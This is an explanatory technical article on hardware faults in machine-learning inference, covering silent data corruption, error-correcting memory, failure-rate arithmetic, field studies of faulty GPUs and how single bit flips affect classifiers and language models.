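# Hardware and computer architecture for machine-learning inference that tolerates faults and uncertainty

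## How a wrong answer can arise between input and output

Fault-tolerant inference hardware is computing equipment that keeps giving usable answers from a machine-learning model when part of it malfunctions. Inference means running a trained model on a new input to get an output, such as the label "truck" for a photograph. Engineers have built computers that tolerate broken parts for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model can give a wrong answer even when the hardware works perfectly, so designers also need some estimate of how far to trust the model.

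Large models mostly run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies incoming numbers by weights (numbers fixed during training), adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. A layer computes y = f(Wx), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, and f is the simple function. With many inputs at once, x is also a table, and the layer multiplies two matrices.

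Inference requires a large amount of arithmetic. According to *Reliability Analysis for ML/AI Hardware* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021), ResNet-50, a common image classifier, performs 3.7 billion multiplications to label a single picture. Most language models are transformers, which also do a lot of arithmetic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts six matrix multiplications in the attention part of each transformer layer and two large ones in the part that follows.

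### Where the numbers live and how chips write them

A wrong value must be held in some part of the hardware. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, by Li, Hari and colleagues, describes a general accelerator in which a grid of processing elements, each with a multiplier and an adder, does the arithmetic. Latches, circuits that hold a bit between one step and the next, carry values through the arithmetic. Small buffers beside each element and a larger shared buffer keep values on the chip for reuse, and main memory (DRAM) holds the whole model. A GPU has the same parts under other names. MLC's *Blackwell SM Architecture*, a guide to a recent NVIDIA design, lists matrix units called tensor cores, registers, 228 kilobytes of shared memory in each block of the chip, and global memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has 160 such blocks and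 208 billion transistors.

How far a wrong value spreads depends on where it occurs. A latch holds a value for one step, so a flipped bit there usually corrupts one product or one sum. Every inference uses the weights in main memory, so if a bit flips in one of them, each later inference uses the wrong weight until somebody reloads the model.

The number format also matters. Accelerators use short formats to save space and energy. Float16 uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction, so a number has the form ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15). Bfloat16, which Lei and colleagues describe as standard in training language models, moves three bits from the fraction to the exponent, so it covers a much wider range with less precision. In int8, a value is a whole number from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scale factor chosen beforehand. The table shows how one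 bit flip changes the value 0.75 in each format.

| Format | Layout | Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | highest exponent bit | 49,152 |
| bfloat16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction | highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10^38 |
| int8, scale 1/128 | 8-bit signed whole number | sign bit | −0.25 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the float16 number would have changed 0.75 by less than a thousandth. The effect on the final answer therefore depends heavily on which bit flips.

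### Fault, error, failure

Dependable computing distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

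Li and colleagues illustrate the chain from fault to error to failure with a self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bird. Suppose a high-energy particle produced by cosmic radiation strikes a latch and flips the highest exponent bit of a float16 activation. The flipped bit is the fault. It changes the activation from 0.75 to 49,152, and this wrong value is the error. The next layer multiplies the value by weights and adds the products to sums whose other terms are mostly small, so the one huge term dominates each sum. The distortion spreads through the later layers until "bird" has the highest score. The failure occurs when the car's planning software receives that wrong label. For the planning software, the label is an external fault, and the chain starts again.

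An error can also disappear before it affects the output, which engineers call masking. The next step may overwrite the bad value before anything reads it. If the flip had made the value hugely negative before a function that turns negatives into zero, the only damage would have been one missing activation, and the network might still have answered "truck". Much of the low-overhead protection for neural networks depends on masking.

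The error in the bird case is dangerous because the system doesn't detect it. Meta (2025), which runs one of the largest fleets of such chips, uses the term silent data corruption for hardware that miscomputes without leaving a detectable trace, so that applications go on to use the wrong result. The company adds that during inference, a persistent corruption of this kind can affect thousands of users and bypass privacy and integrity policies.

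### Faults that pass, return or stay

A transient fault happens once and leaves the hardware undamaged. The textbook example is a particle strike that flips a bit, which engineers call a soft error. Many circuits on the chip switching together can also flip a bit by briefly lowering the supply voltage. A permanent fault remains in the hardware. Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, give the example of electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of a wire. Researchers usually model a permanent fault as a "stuck-at" fault, in which one wire always reads 0 or always reads 1.

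Intermittent faults come and go in the same place. Deutsch and colleagues name increased resistance as a cause, because it can leave a circuit just fast enough to work most of the time but too slow at some temperature, voltage or combination of input values. On one of the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, one of 50 identical runs of a small training program went wrong. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. When the fault occurred, the GPU returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

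A permanent fault can cause wrong results only some of the time. Lei and colleagues class every incident they detected as permanent because the trouble recurred on the same devices, although no incident reappeared on every run. The defect is always there, but only some computations trigger it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until it is triggered, and active when it is. In a second study at ByteDance, *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the suspicious workloads on 23 defective GPUs. The share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 100% on some devices down to one in a hundred million.

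A defect can affect only one number format. Zheng and colleagues tested six formats on four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four GPUs computed correctly in float16 and bfloat16, but two gave wrong results in int8 and three in 32-bit arithmetic. An operator who compresses a model from float16 to int8 to save money may therefore move it from a working circuit to a faulty one on the same chip.

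### What memory codes repair

Memory has long had good protection against errors. The simplest form is parity, in which the hardware stores one extra bit with each group of bits, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, so the hardware can detect the error but not locate the flipped bit. Parity misses the error if two bits flip, because the count is even again.

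An error-correcting code (ECC) stores several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data, so that the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*, a manual for its car computers, specifies 10 check bits for every 256 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The pattern of failed checks must distinguish errors in each of the 256 data bits, errors in each of the check bits, and no error. Eight check bits give only 256 patterns, so a ninth is needed, which raises the number to 512. The tenth is a parity bit over everything, which distinguishes one flip from two. On this platform, ECC takes up an eighth of the memory.

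The standard error-correcting code can mistake three bit flips in one group for a single flip and "repair" the wrong bit. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, neutron-beam tests on GPU memory showed multi-bit errors in recognisable patterns. Codes designed around those patterns cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the standard code.

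Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting codes (ECC) in their caches and main memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of GPU operation in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. ECC corrects single-bit flips so routinely there that the system does not log them. When a double-bit flip occurs, the GPU replaces the faulty memory row with a spare, and some GPU models can also stop the programs that were using the bad address. The paper reports that such measures reduced the effect on applications in 70.6% of double-bit cases.

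ECC checks that memory returns the data it received, but it does not check arithmetic. A multiplier produces a new value, and the check bits of its inputs do not show whether that value is right. If the product is wrong, the hardware computes new check bits for the wrong number and stores it, so later ECC checks do not detect the mistake. On defective GPUs in the field, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the number of ECC errors and the wrong results. Their cases come from training, but inference uses the same multipliers. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the design side, where the latches in the arithmetic path become the weakest point once ECC protects the buffers.

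### Counting failures

Engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT from soft errors for a whole chip under the strictest grade of the car-safety standard ISO 26262. At that rate, a single chip running continuously would fail about once every 11,000 years, and a million chips running at once would produce a failure about every four days.

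Detection coverage is the share of harmful errors that a protection catches. Avižienis and colleagues define coverage as the probability that a technique works, given that the fault or error has occurred. If faults arrive at a rate of R per billion hours, a share p of them would change the answer, and a check has coverage c, then R × p × (1 − c) silent failures remain per billion hours. With made-up values of R = 10,000 and p = 1%, an unprotected chip has 100 silent failures per billion hours, or 100 FIT. Li and colleagues built a detector that caught 92.5% of the harmful faults they injected, and that coverage would reduce the rate to 7.5 FIT.

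A coverage figure applies only to the kinds of faults that were tested. Li and colleagues injected one bit flip per run, so their 92.5% is a fair estimate for particle strikes but is of little use for a multiplier whose results are persistently slightly wrong. Avižienis and colleagues treat the mismatch between the faults designers assumed and the faults that occur as a separate shortfall. It is easy to overlook because an experiment built on the same assumption will not reveal it.

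### A chip that works and an answer that is wrong

Software bugs aside, a wrong answer has one of three origins. First, the hardware may miscompute by accident, as in the cases so far. Second, someone may corrupt the hardware on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues mention heating memory chips with a hairdryer to cause errors that open a security hole. An accident and an attack may flip the same bit, but an attacker can aim for the bit that does the most harm, so failure rates averaged over random flips don't apply to attacks. Third, the model itself may be wrong, even when the hardware computes correctly.

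The third origin is an input unlike the training data, which is awkward for a hardware designer because hardware checks don't detect the resulting error. For example, if a classifier's training photographs showed trucks only upright, and the camera now sees one lying on its side in snow, the classifier may output "bird" with a score of 0.97 even though every transistor works. ECC detects no errors in the stored bits. A second chip running the same model also outputs "bird", and a check of the matrix products passes because the products are correct. The car's planning software receives the same wrong answer as in the failure that the particle caused.

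Hardware faults and model errors differ in what counts as correct. For a hardware fault, the correct output is whatever a healthy chip would have computed, and another healthy chip can supply it. Li and colleagues accordingly define silent corruption as a top label that differs from the label of the fault-free run. By that definition, misreading the overturned truck is not a failure, but a bit flip that happened to change a wrong "bird" label to the right "truck" would be. The definition is reasonable for measuring hardware. The review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications (2023)* states the assumption behind such work, which is that the model is as good as its designers could make it and the input is genuine. When the model misreads the truck, the machine has no correct answer to compare its output with. Avižienis and colleagues do recognise failures in which a system meets its specification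 but the specification did not describe what people needed, and they concede that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences.

A hardware designer can still change the circuits, the number of copies of a computation, the checks on its results, the number formats, and what the system does after an alarm. For circuits, Li and colleagues report that one hardened latch design cuts its failure rate 6.3-fold for 15% more area, while a triplicated latch cuts it a millionfold at 3.5 times the area. By using the larger designs only for the bits that matter most, they lowered the failure rate of the latches a hundredfold for about 20% more latch area. Hardening would not have helped the model recognize the overturned truck. Extra hardware can raise an alarm by running several different models or estimating how much doubt comes from gaps in what the model has learned, but only retraining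 on data that includes such trucks changes the model's own output.

Retraining can also help against hardware faults. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes accelerators that bypass a broken processing element and feed in a zero in its place, with the model then retrained to make up for the loss. Retraining is slow and needs data that may not be available once the product is in use. A model trained on a faulty chip may also be less accurate on other chips. Deutsch and colleagues trained an image classifier, AlexNet, on a simulated accelerator with one bit stuck at zero. Accuracy looked normal throughout training but was much lower when they tested the model without the fault. They hypothesize that the model had adapted to the broken bit.

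## How often hardware silently computes wrong results

The first field counts of silent corruption came from ordinary processors (CPUs). *Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, 2021) reported a few miscomputing cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta, 2021) described hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 361 in a million, or about one in 2,800, corrupted data.

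In 2025, Meta reported about one silent fault per thousand AI hardware devices, nearly three times Alibaba's share. By contrast, it said soft errors had fallen to one per million devices. Meta attributes the rise in silent faults to the denser circuitry of accelerators. It gives neither a time period nor the number of devices behind the figure, so the figure is only a rough share of faulty parts and can't be converted into a failure rate.

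The share of chips that are faulty also doesn't show how often those chips make errors. Large training runs give a better idea, because thousands of chips compute for weeks and engineers investigate the interruptions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two such runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That comes to about 21 million GPU-hours, with one such interruption per 3.5 million. Google's estimate doesn't include the number of chips, so we can't calculate a comparable rate. Meta's count includes only the cases that stopped the job and that somebody traced to hardware.

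### Thirty-five million GPU-hours at ByteDance

Lei and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built a detector called Aegis to look for the cases that don't stop the job. They ran it during 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's language-model training. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a training loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic).

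Silent hardware errors are hard to count. Checks that need little compute compare sums that should agree, but ordinary rounding in bfloat16 also makes the sums differ, so a strict check repeatedly raises false alarms on healthy GPUs. Recomputing everything would distinguish errors from rounding but would take far too much compute. Aegis therefore looks for possible errors first and verifies them later.

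The sensing stage runs alongside training and has two kinds of check. The first compares sums for matrix multiplications and for attention, and flags any difference above a threshold. To limit the amount of verification, the threshold rises after an alarm, for instance to double, and falls back when no more alarms follow. The second check relies on the fact that training software saves memory by discarding many activations and recomputing them later. Aegis reduces the original and the recomputed activations to a short fingerprint each. On a healthy GPU, the two fingerprints are identical if the software does every operation in a fixed order.

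When a sum looks wrong, Aegis saves a small slice of the data, such as one row of the input and the matching row of the output, and adds a task to a queue. The GPU works through the queue while it would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs, and finishes any remaining tasks in a short slot at the end of each training step. For each task, it repeats the suspicious calculation and compares the bits. Aegis reports corruption as confirmed only if the repeat disagrees with the saved result or, for the other kind of check, if the two fingerprints differ.

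The overhead is 0.86% in production because Aegis applies its sum checks to only a sample of operations, so the count of 18 is a minimum. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the overhead averaged 2.35% with sum checks on every category of matrix multiplication. Lei and colleagues looked for missed cases by replaying whole jobs and examining unexplained crashes, and found one more faulty GPU, whose error lay outside the part of the model that Aegis covers. Aegis also issued 21 weaker warnings, which it raises when one GPU's sums are off by far more than those of other GPUs doing the same operation. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU over a month, and no offline tool could find anything wrong with it.

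The faults were hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues repeated the faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times on the GPU that had gone wrong in one of 50 identical training runs, and estimated an error rate of two in a billion. That rate must be per output value, since one bad repetition in 920,000 would already be about one in a million. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, errors appeared only within certain ranges of values, so a test using values outside those ranges would have missed the fault. Another GPU passed every offline test right after a reboot, but a month later the corruption returned and the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault as before.

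In one case, a single bit of a stored 32-bit number changed before the GPU read it back, and the memory's error-correcting code (ECC) did not report an error. Zheng and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance's GPUs, rule out ECC-protected memory as a source of the corruption they studied. One incident is weak evidence against their conclusion, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that ECC memory is always reliable.

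### What the average hides

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 510 FIT. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident roughly every 19 hours.

That average doesn't describe any actual GPU well. Nearly all the GPUs caused no incident, while the 13 bad ones could err again at intervals from seconds to days, so the number of incidents depends partly on how quickly the operator removes a GPU after its first one. Aegis found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as the bad GPUs left the pool. For the imaginary fleet of 100,000, those rates mean one incident every 13 hours in the first half and one every 35 hours in the second.

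Counting faulty GPUs instead of incidents gives one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. With only 13 faulty GPUs, chance alone makes that rate uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction. Each job used around 10,000 GPUs. If the same 10,000 ran every job, 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure. But Lei and colleagues count GPU-hours, not distinct GPUs, so the match may be a coincidence.

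The difference matters to someone who relies on the answers. Suppose one GPU in a thousand is defective and a defective GPU corrupts one answer in 10,000 (the second number is invented). Across the fleet, one answer in ten million is wrong, which many services could tolerate. But for customers whose requests go to the defective GPU, one answer in 10,000 is wrong until someone removes it. Finding a few defective devices therefore requires different tools from protecting every device against rare accidental errors.

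According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), most studies of fault tolerance in deep learning have looked at transient faults, while evidence from production training points to permanent or marginal defects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored and studies them by simulation, with faults injected into individual logic gates of a production-class GPU design over three million simulator-hours. Such work can show how a given defect would affect a result, but field data is needed to determine how many GPUs have the defect.

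### Fifteen faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon, measured how machines already known to be faulty behave when training a model. A cloud provider lent them 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed its stress tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every instruction. All the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

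Ma and colleagues compared the two nodes' values after each attention block and each feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that follows attention). They then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones, so that errors in one layer wouldn't spread to the next and distort the count. They did this in both the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. For each node they recorded the share of values that differed and the average relative size of the differences, where 1 means the error was as large as the correct value. The table shows selected results, with sizes from the worst step.

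| Node | Wrong values, attention, forward pass | Relative size | Wrong values, feed-forward, backward pass | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 318 | 1 in 9,300 | 7,680 |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 119 | 1 in 26 million | 9.6 × 10^12 |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 1.0 | 1 in 17 billion | 0.08 |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 330 million | 0.38 |
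| 15 | none | – | 1 in 135 trillion | 0.02 |
| 2, 3 and 12 | none | – | none | – |

The errors differed by many orders of magnitude between nodes and were also uneven over time. Node 7 computed correctly for most of the run and then produced bursts of wrong values. Nodes 10 and 11 were at their worst in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the heavier load at the start of a training run.

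Nodes 2, 3 and 12 produced no errors in the first experiment, although they had failed the provider's tests. In a second experiment, the researchers synchronised the nodes only once per training step, and all three showed a deviation, though node 3's was tiny. Node 14, which had rarely produced errors in the first experiment, now produced them at every step. This is probably because the constant comparison in the first experiment kept the accelerators waiting, and a less busy chip triggers its defect less often. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that the error rates of two defective GPUs fell when they added heavy monitoring. The shares in the table are therefore probably too low for a node working at full speed.

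Whether a faulty node makes errors can also depend on the size of the model. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, tested 12 faulty nodes. One computed correctly with a model whose layers were 1,024 values wide but made errors at a width of 2,048. Another showed no corruption at a width of 2,304 but produced NaN at 6,144. They suggest that a small model may not use the faulty unit or load the chip heavily enough to trigger the fault.

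Neither study can give a rate of occurrence, because the sample included only nodes that had failed a test. It therefore contains no defects that the provider's tests miss.

### Most of the evidence comes from training

All the GPU-hour figures and node measurements so far come from training, and none of these studies gives a field rate for inference. Meta warns about corruption during inference but gives no number. NVIDIA's conference talk *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training* calls the effect of silent corruption on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

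Software bugs can also degrade a model's output without raising an error. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 such bugs from real use of vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for many users at once. Its diagnostic tool compares the intermediate results of the suspect program with those of a trusted one and looks for where they diverge. The tool identified the right component at the first attempt in 80% of cases and found four new bugs, which the developers confirmed. An operator whose model starts giving odd answers therefore has many software causes to rule out before suspecting a chip. At ByteDance, according to Zheng and colleagues, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug that did not exist.

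The closest thing to inference data is the forward pass in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, since inference is only a forward pass. Nine of the 15 nodes produced wrong values in that pass, three (5, 13 and 15) did so only in the backward pass, and three (2, 3 and 12) did so in neither. Some hardware that ruins a training run might therefore run inference correctly, though the second experiment gives reason not to rely on this. Inference also differs from training in its number formats, its batch sizes and how heavily it loads the chip, and each of these can trigger a defect or keep it from appearing.

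Defects should be about as common in chips used for inference as in the same chips used for training, but they are harder to find during inference. The fingerprint checks found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and they add little computation because training already computes many activations twice. Inference computes them once, so an operator would have to add the second computation. Engineers also monitor a training job's loss curve around the clock, and corruption sometimes makes it spike. A chatbot's wrong answer goes to one user, who has no other answer to compare it with.

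### Screening the fleet

If a few devices cause most of the wrong results, operators can test every device and remove the faulty ones. Meta uses three tools to find them. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests when a machine is down for maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A device that becomes faulty at a random point in that cycle keeps running for three to four weeks, on average, before its next test. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel analyses the exceptions that applications raise, such as crashes, and looks for ones that point to a particular processor core, without running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

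Hardware Sentinel did much worse on GPUs, catching 17.5% of the defective ones that Zheng and colleagues tried it on. The method depends on an exception, and a multiplication with a slightly wrong result doesn't raise one. On the GPUs they examined, clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and status registers looked the same as on healthy devices.

Stress tests also miss many faulty devices. Wan and colleagues put the recall of NVIDIA's diagnostic suite, the share of faulty devices it flags, at 70% in ByteDance's production environment. Lei and colleagues found that it flagged only two of eight faulty GPUs. They attribute the gap to selection, since ByteDance had already stress-tested those eight GPUs before letting them into the training cluster and so had screened out GPUs with easily detected faults. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the vendor's tools found 30% of defective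 GPUs and GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, found 20%. A method that searches for inputs likely to expose a fault found 37.5%.

Even these figures may overstate the tests' recall, because researchers can only measure it against devices that some method has already caught. A defective GPU that every method has missed is counted as healthy.

Defects are hard to catch partly because a test may have to be repeated many times. If a defect appears with probability p on each run of a test, n independent runs catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. The GPU that failed one training run in 50 would need about 150 runs, and it would pass a single run 98% of the time. At the lowest rate Zheng and colleagues observed, one in a hundred million, the test would have to run about 300 million times.

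Repeating a test doesn't help if it never supplies the input that triggers the fault. Meta points out that there are far too many possible data values to try, and that voltage, frequency and temperature also matter. Wan and colleagues therefore added a test that runs a small language model with fixed inputs on every machine and compares the outputs. This is closer to real work than a synthetic test, but its inputs are still a tiny sample of what a production job will process. Zheng and colleagues replayed the suspect job itself, with its own data, and their system has identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. But this method works only after something has raised suspicion, which may not happen in inference.

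GPUs can also start computing wrong results as they age. Zheng and colleagues traced when each GPU's corruption first appeared. Testing before deployment found a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within the first two months of use, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year. Even a thorough acceptance test on delivery would therefore have come too early to catch most of these faults. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the computing circuits. Once a GPU had started making errors, it usually got worse.

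Operators also can't test whenever they like. The provider that supplied nodes to Ma and colleagues tests a machine on installation and again when a customer returns it, so a machine used to train a model for several months goes untested for all that time. Some of the 15 nodes had passed at first and failed only after such use.

### Radiation, on the ground and in orbit

Particle strikes hardly appear in these field studies, and Lei and colleagues attributed none of their incidents to one. But with zero events in 35 million GPU-hours, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about three events in that time, or 86 FIT. The real bound is higher because Aegis checks only a sample of operations. A chip could therefore have several times the 10 FIT that the strictest car-safety grade allows for soft errors without a study of this size detecting it. To measure rates that low, engineers put chips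 in a particle beam, which delivers years of exposure in hours.

Plans for data centres in orbit have led to new beam tests, since satellites are exposed to far more high-energy protons than machines on the ground. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports one such test on Google's TPU. The team ran a standard TPU system in a 67-MeV proton beam wide enough to cover both the logic chip and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Memory errors too large for ECC to repair halted the tests. The system also crashed about once for every 5,000 rad of radiation each chip absorbed.

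*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives Google's expected dose in orbit as about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. If crashes scale with dose, one chip would crash about every 33 years, and a satellite cluster of 1,000 chips would have a crash about every 12 days. This conversion is rough because protons in orbit have a wide range of energies and the beam had only one. These failures are also detectable. A crash stops the work and an uncorrectable memory error raises an alarm, so the operator knows to run the job again.

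The same 2026 paper rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they are slower and several manufacturing generations behind. It proposes handling bit errors with error-correcting codes, or by detecting them and recovering. Codes in memory would not protect the arithmetic, so its reliability would depend largely on how well errors are detected.

A smaller experiment did record silent corruption. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) tested an unprotected accelerator, built on a commercial programmable chip, running a small image classifier called ResNet-20. Under protons of 20 to 58 MeV, the system sometimes became unavailable and sometimes produced wrong output without warning. The program could keep running while the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal.

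All nine onsets occurred with a beam four centimetres wide, which also hit the separate memory chips and other circuitry on the board. None occurred with a two-centimetre beam centred on the main chip. The accelerator's arithmetic may therefore not have caused them, and hardening only that chip might not have prevented them.

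## When a corrupted value changes the answer

The number of faulty chips doesn't show how many answers are wrong, because many wrong values inside a network may not affect its answer. The propagation probability, p in the earlier formula R × p × (1 − c), is the chance that the output is wrong given that a fault has put a wrong value into the computation. If 99 in 100 of these errors are masked, meaning that they don't make the output wrong, p is 1%.

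### What one flipped bit does to a number

Float16 stores 0.5 as 1.0 × 2^(14 − 15), so the exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the field holds 30 and the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the value becomes about 0.5005. In bfloat16, the top-bit flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, as Sun, Coalson and colleagues point out in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025).

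It also matters whether a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Numbers of magnitude 2 or more have a 1 in the top exponent bit, so flipping it shrinks them. In float16, for example, 3 becomes about 0.00003. But most values in a network are close to zero and have a 0 in that bit, so flipping it makes them much larger. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits changed the answer more often than flips from 1 to 0.

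Several steps besides the function that turns negatives into zero can mask an error. Pooling layers, common in image classifiers, keep only the largest of a few neighbouring values. Normalisation layers rescale values by their typical size, which brings a huge value back into range but also shrinks the correct values beside it. A classifier reports only the label with the highest score, so an error that leaves the order of the scores unchanged has no effect. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet running in float16, zeroing and pooling masked 84% of faults before the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the faults that got that far changed the ranking of the labels.

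### Four image classifiers in 2017

In the 2017 experiment, the team simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers in six number formats. They injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one per run, and counted how often the top label changed. Li and colleagues recall in their 2025 retrospective that before the experiment, engineers thought neural networks were largely immune to soft errors.

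Most of the probabilities were low. A classifier called NiN changed its label in 1.62% of runs in 32-bit floating point and 0.28% in 16-bit floating point. AlexNet did so in 0.38% and 0.32% of runs, respectively. The retrospective also includes later studies of other networks, with rates from 0.09% to about 1%.

The chance that a corrupted value changes the answer also depends on the number format. Fixed-point formats store a number with a set count of bits before and after the binary point. For AlexNet, the probability of a changed answer rose to 7.19% in a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 bits for the whole-number part, about 240 times the probability in a format with five. Flipping the highest bit below the sign changes a value by about a million in the wide format and by 16 in the narrow one. For another classifier, CaffeNet, a flip in that bit changed the label 26.65% of the time in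 the wide format and 0.22% in the narrow one. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a format with just enough range for the network's values.

Even if each bit flip is unlikely to change the answer, a chip can still have a high failure rate because it has so many bits. Li and colleagues estimated the raw rate of flips at 20.49 FIT (events per billion hours) per megabit. They scaled Eyeriss, a published accelerator, to a newer manufacturing process, which gave it 1,344 processing elements with 3.52 kilobytes of weight storage each. That storage totals about 38 megabits, so it would have about 775 flips per billion hours. If only 1% of them changed the answer, this storage alone would contribute nearly 8 FIT, most of the 10 FIT that the strictest car-safety grade allows for the whole chip.

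### One flipped bit in a language model

Errors can spread in more ways in a language model. These models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. It then generates one token at a time, using the cache and the tokens so far. An error can pass from layer to layer, stay in the cache, or produce a wrong token that the model then uses as input.

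*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three open-weight models of about four to nine billion parameters, from Microsoft (Phi), DeepSeek and Google (Gemma). The 13 tasks covered multiple-choice reasoning, questions in many languages, mathematics and programming. Each question had ten trials, and each trial flipped one bit at a random place. A flip in an activation simulated an arithmetic fault and directly affected one pass through the model. A flip in a weight simulated a memory fault and stayed until the answer was complete. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so a fault-free run gave the same answer every time.

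The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the three models. Huang and colleagues treat the pass that produces the first output token as a separate stage.

| Task (accuracy without faults) | Flipped value | During prefill | At the first output token | At a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (83.7) | activation | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| | weight | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
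| GSM8K, school mathematics (61.2) | activation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| | weight | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval, programming (42.4) | activation | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | weight | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The 4.2 and 5.0 are the largest average losses for multiple-choice and generative tasks. On BoolQ the first token is the answer, so later faults don't affect the result. In programming, the corrupted weight does more damage than the corrupted activation because the model keeps using it for every later token. Sun and colleagues traced another reason to matrix multiplication over many tokens, where a bad weight corrupts one value for every token, while a bad activation initially corrupts the values of only one token. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* also reports that memory faults are more damaging, with a single fault reducing performance by up to 3.7%.

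Accuracy understates how many answers changed, because a flip that turns a wrong answer into a right one cancels a flip that does the reverse. Sun and colleagues even saw accuracy rise under arithmetic faults on one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring whether the label changed.

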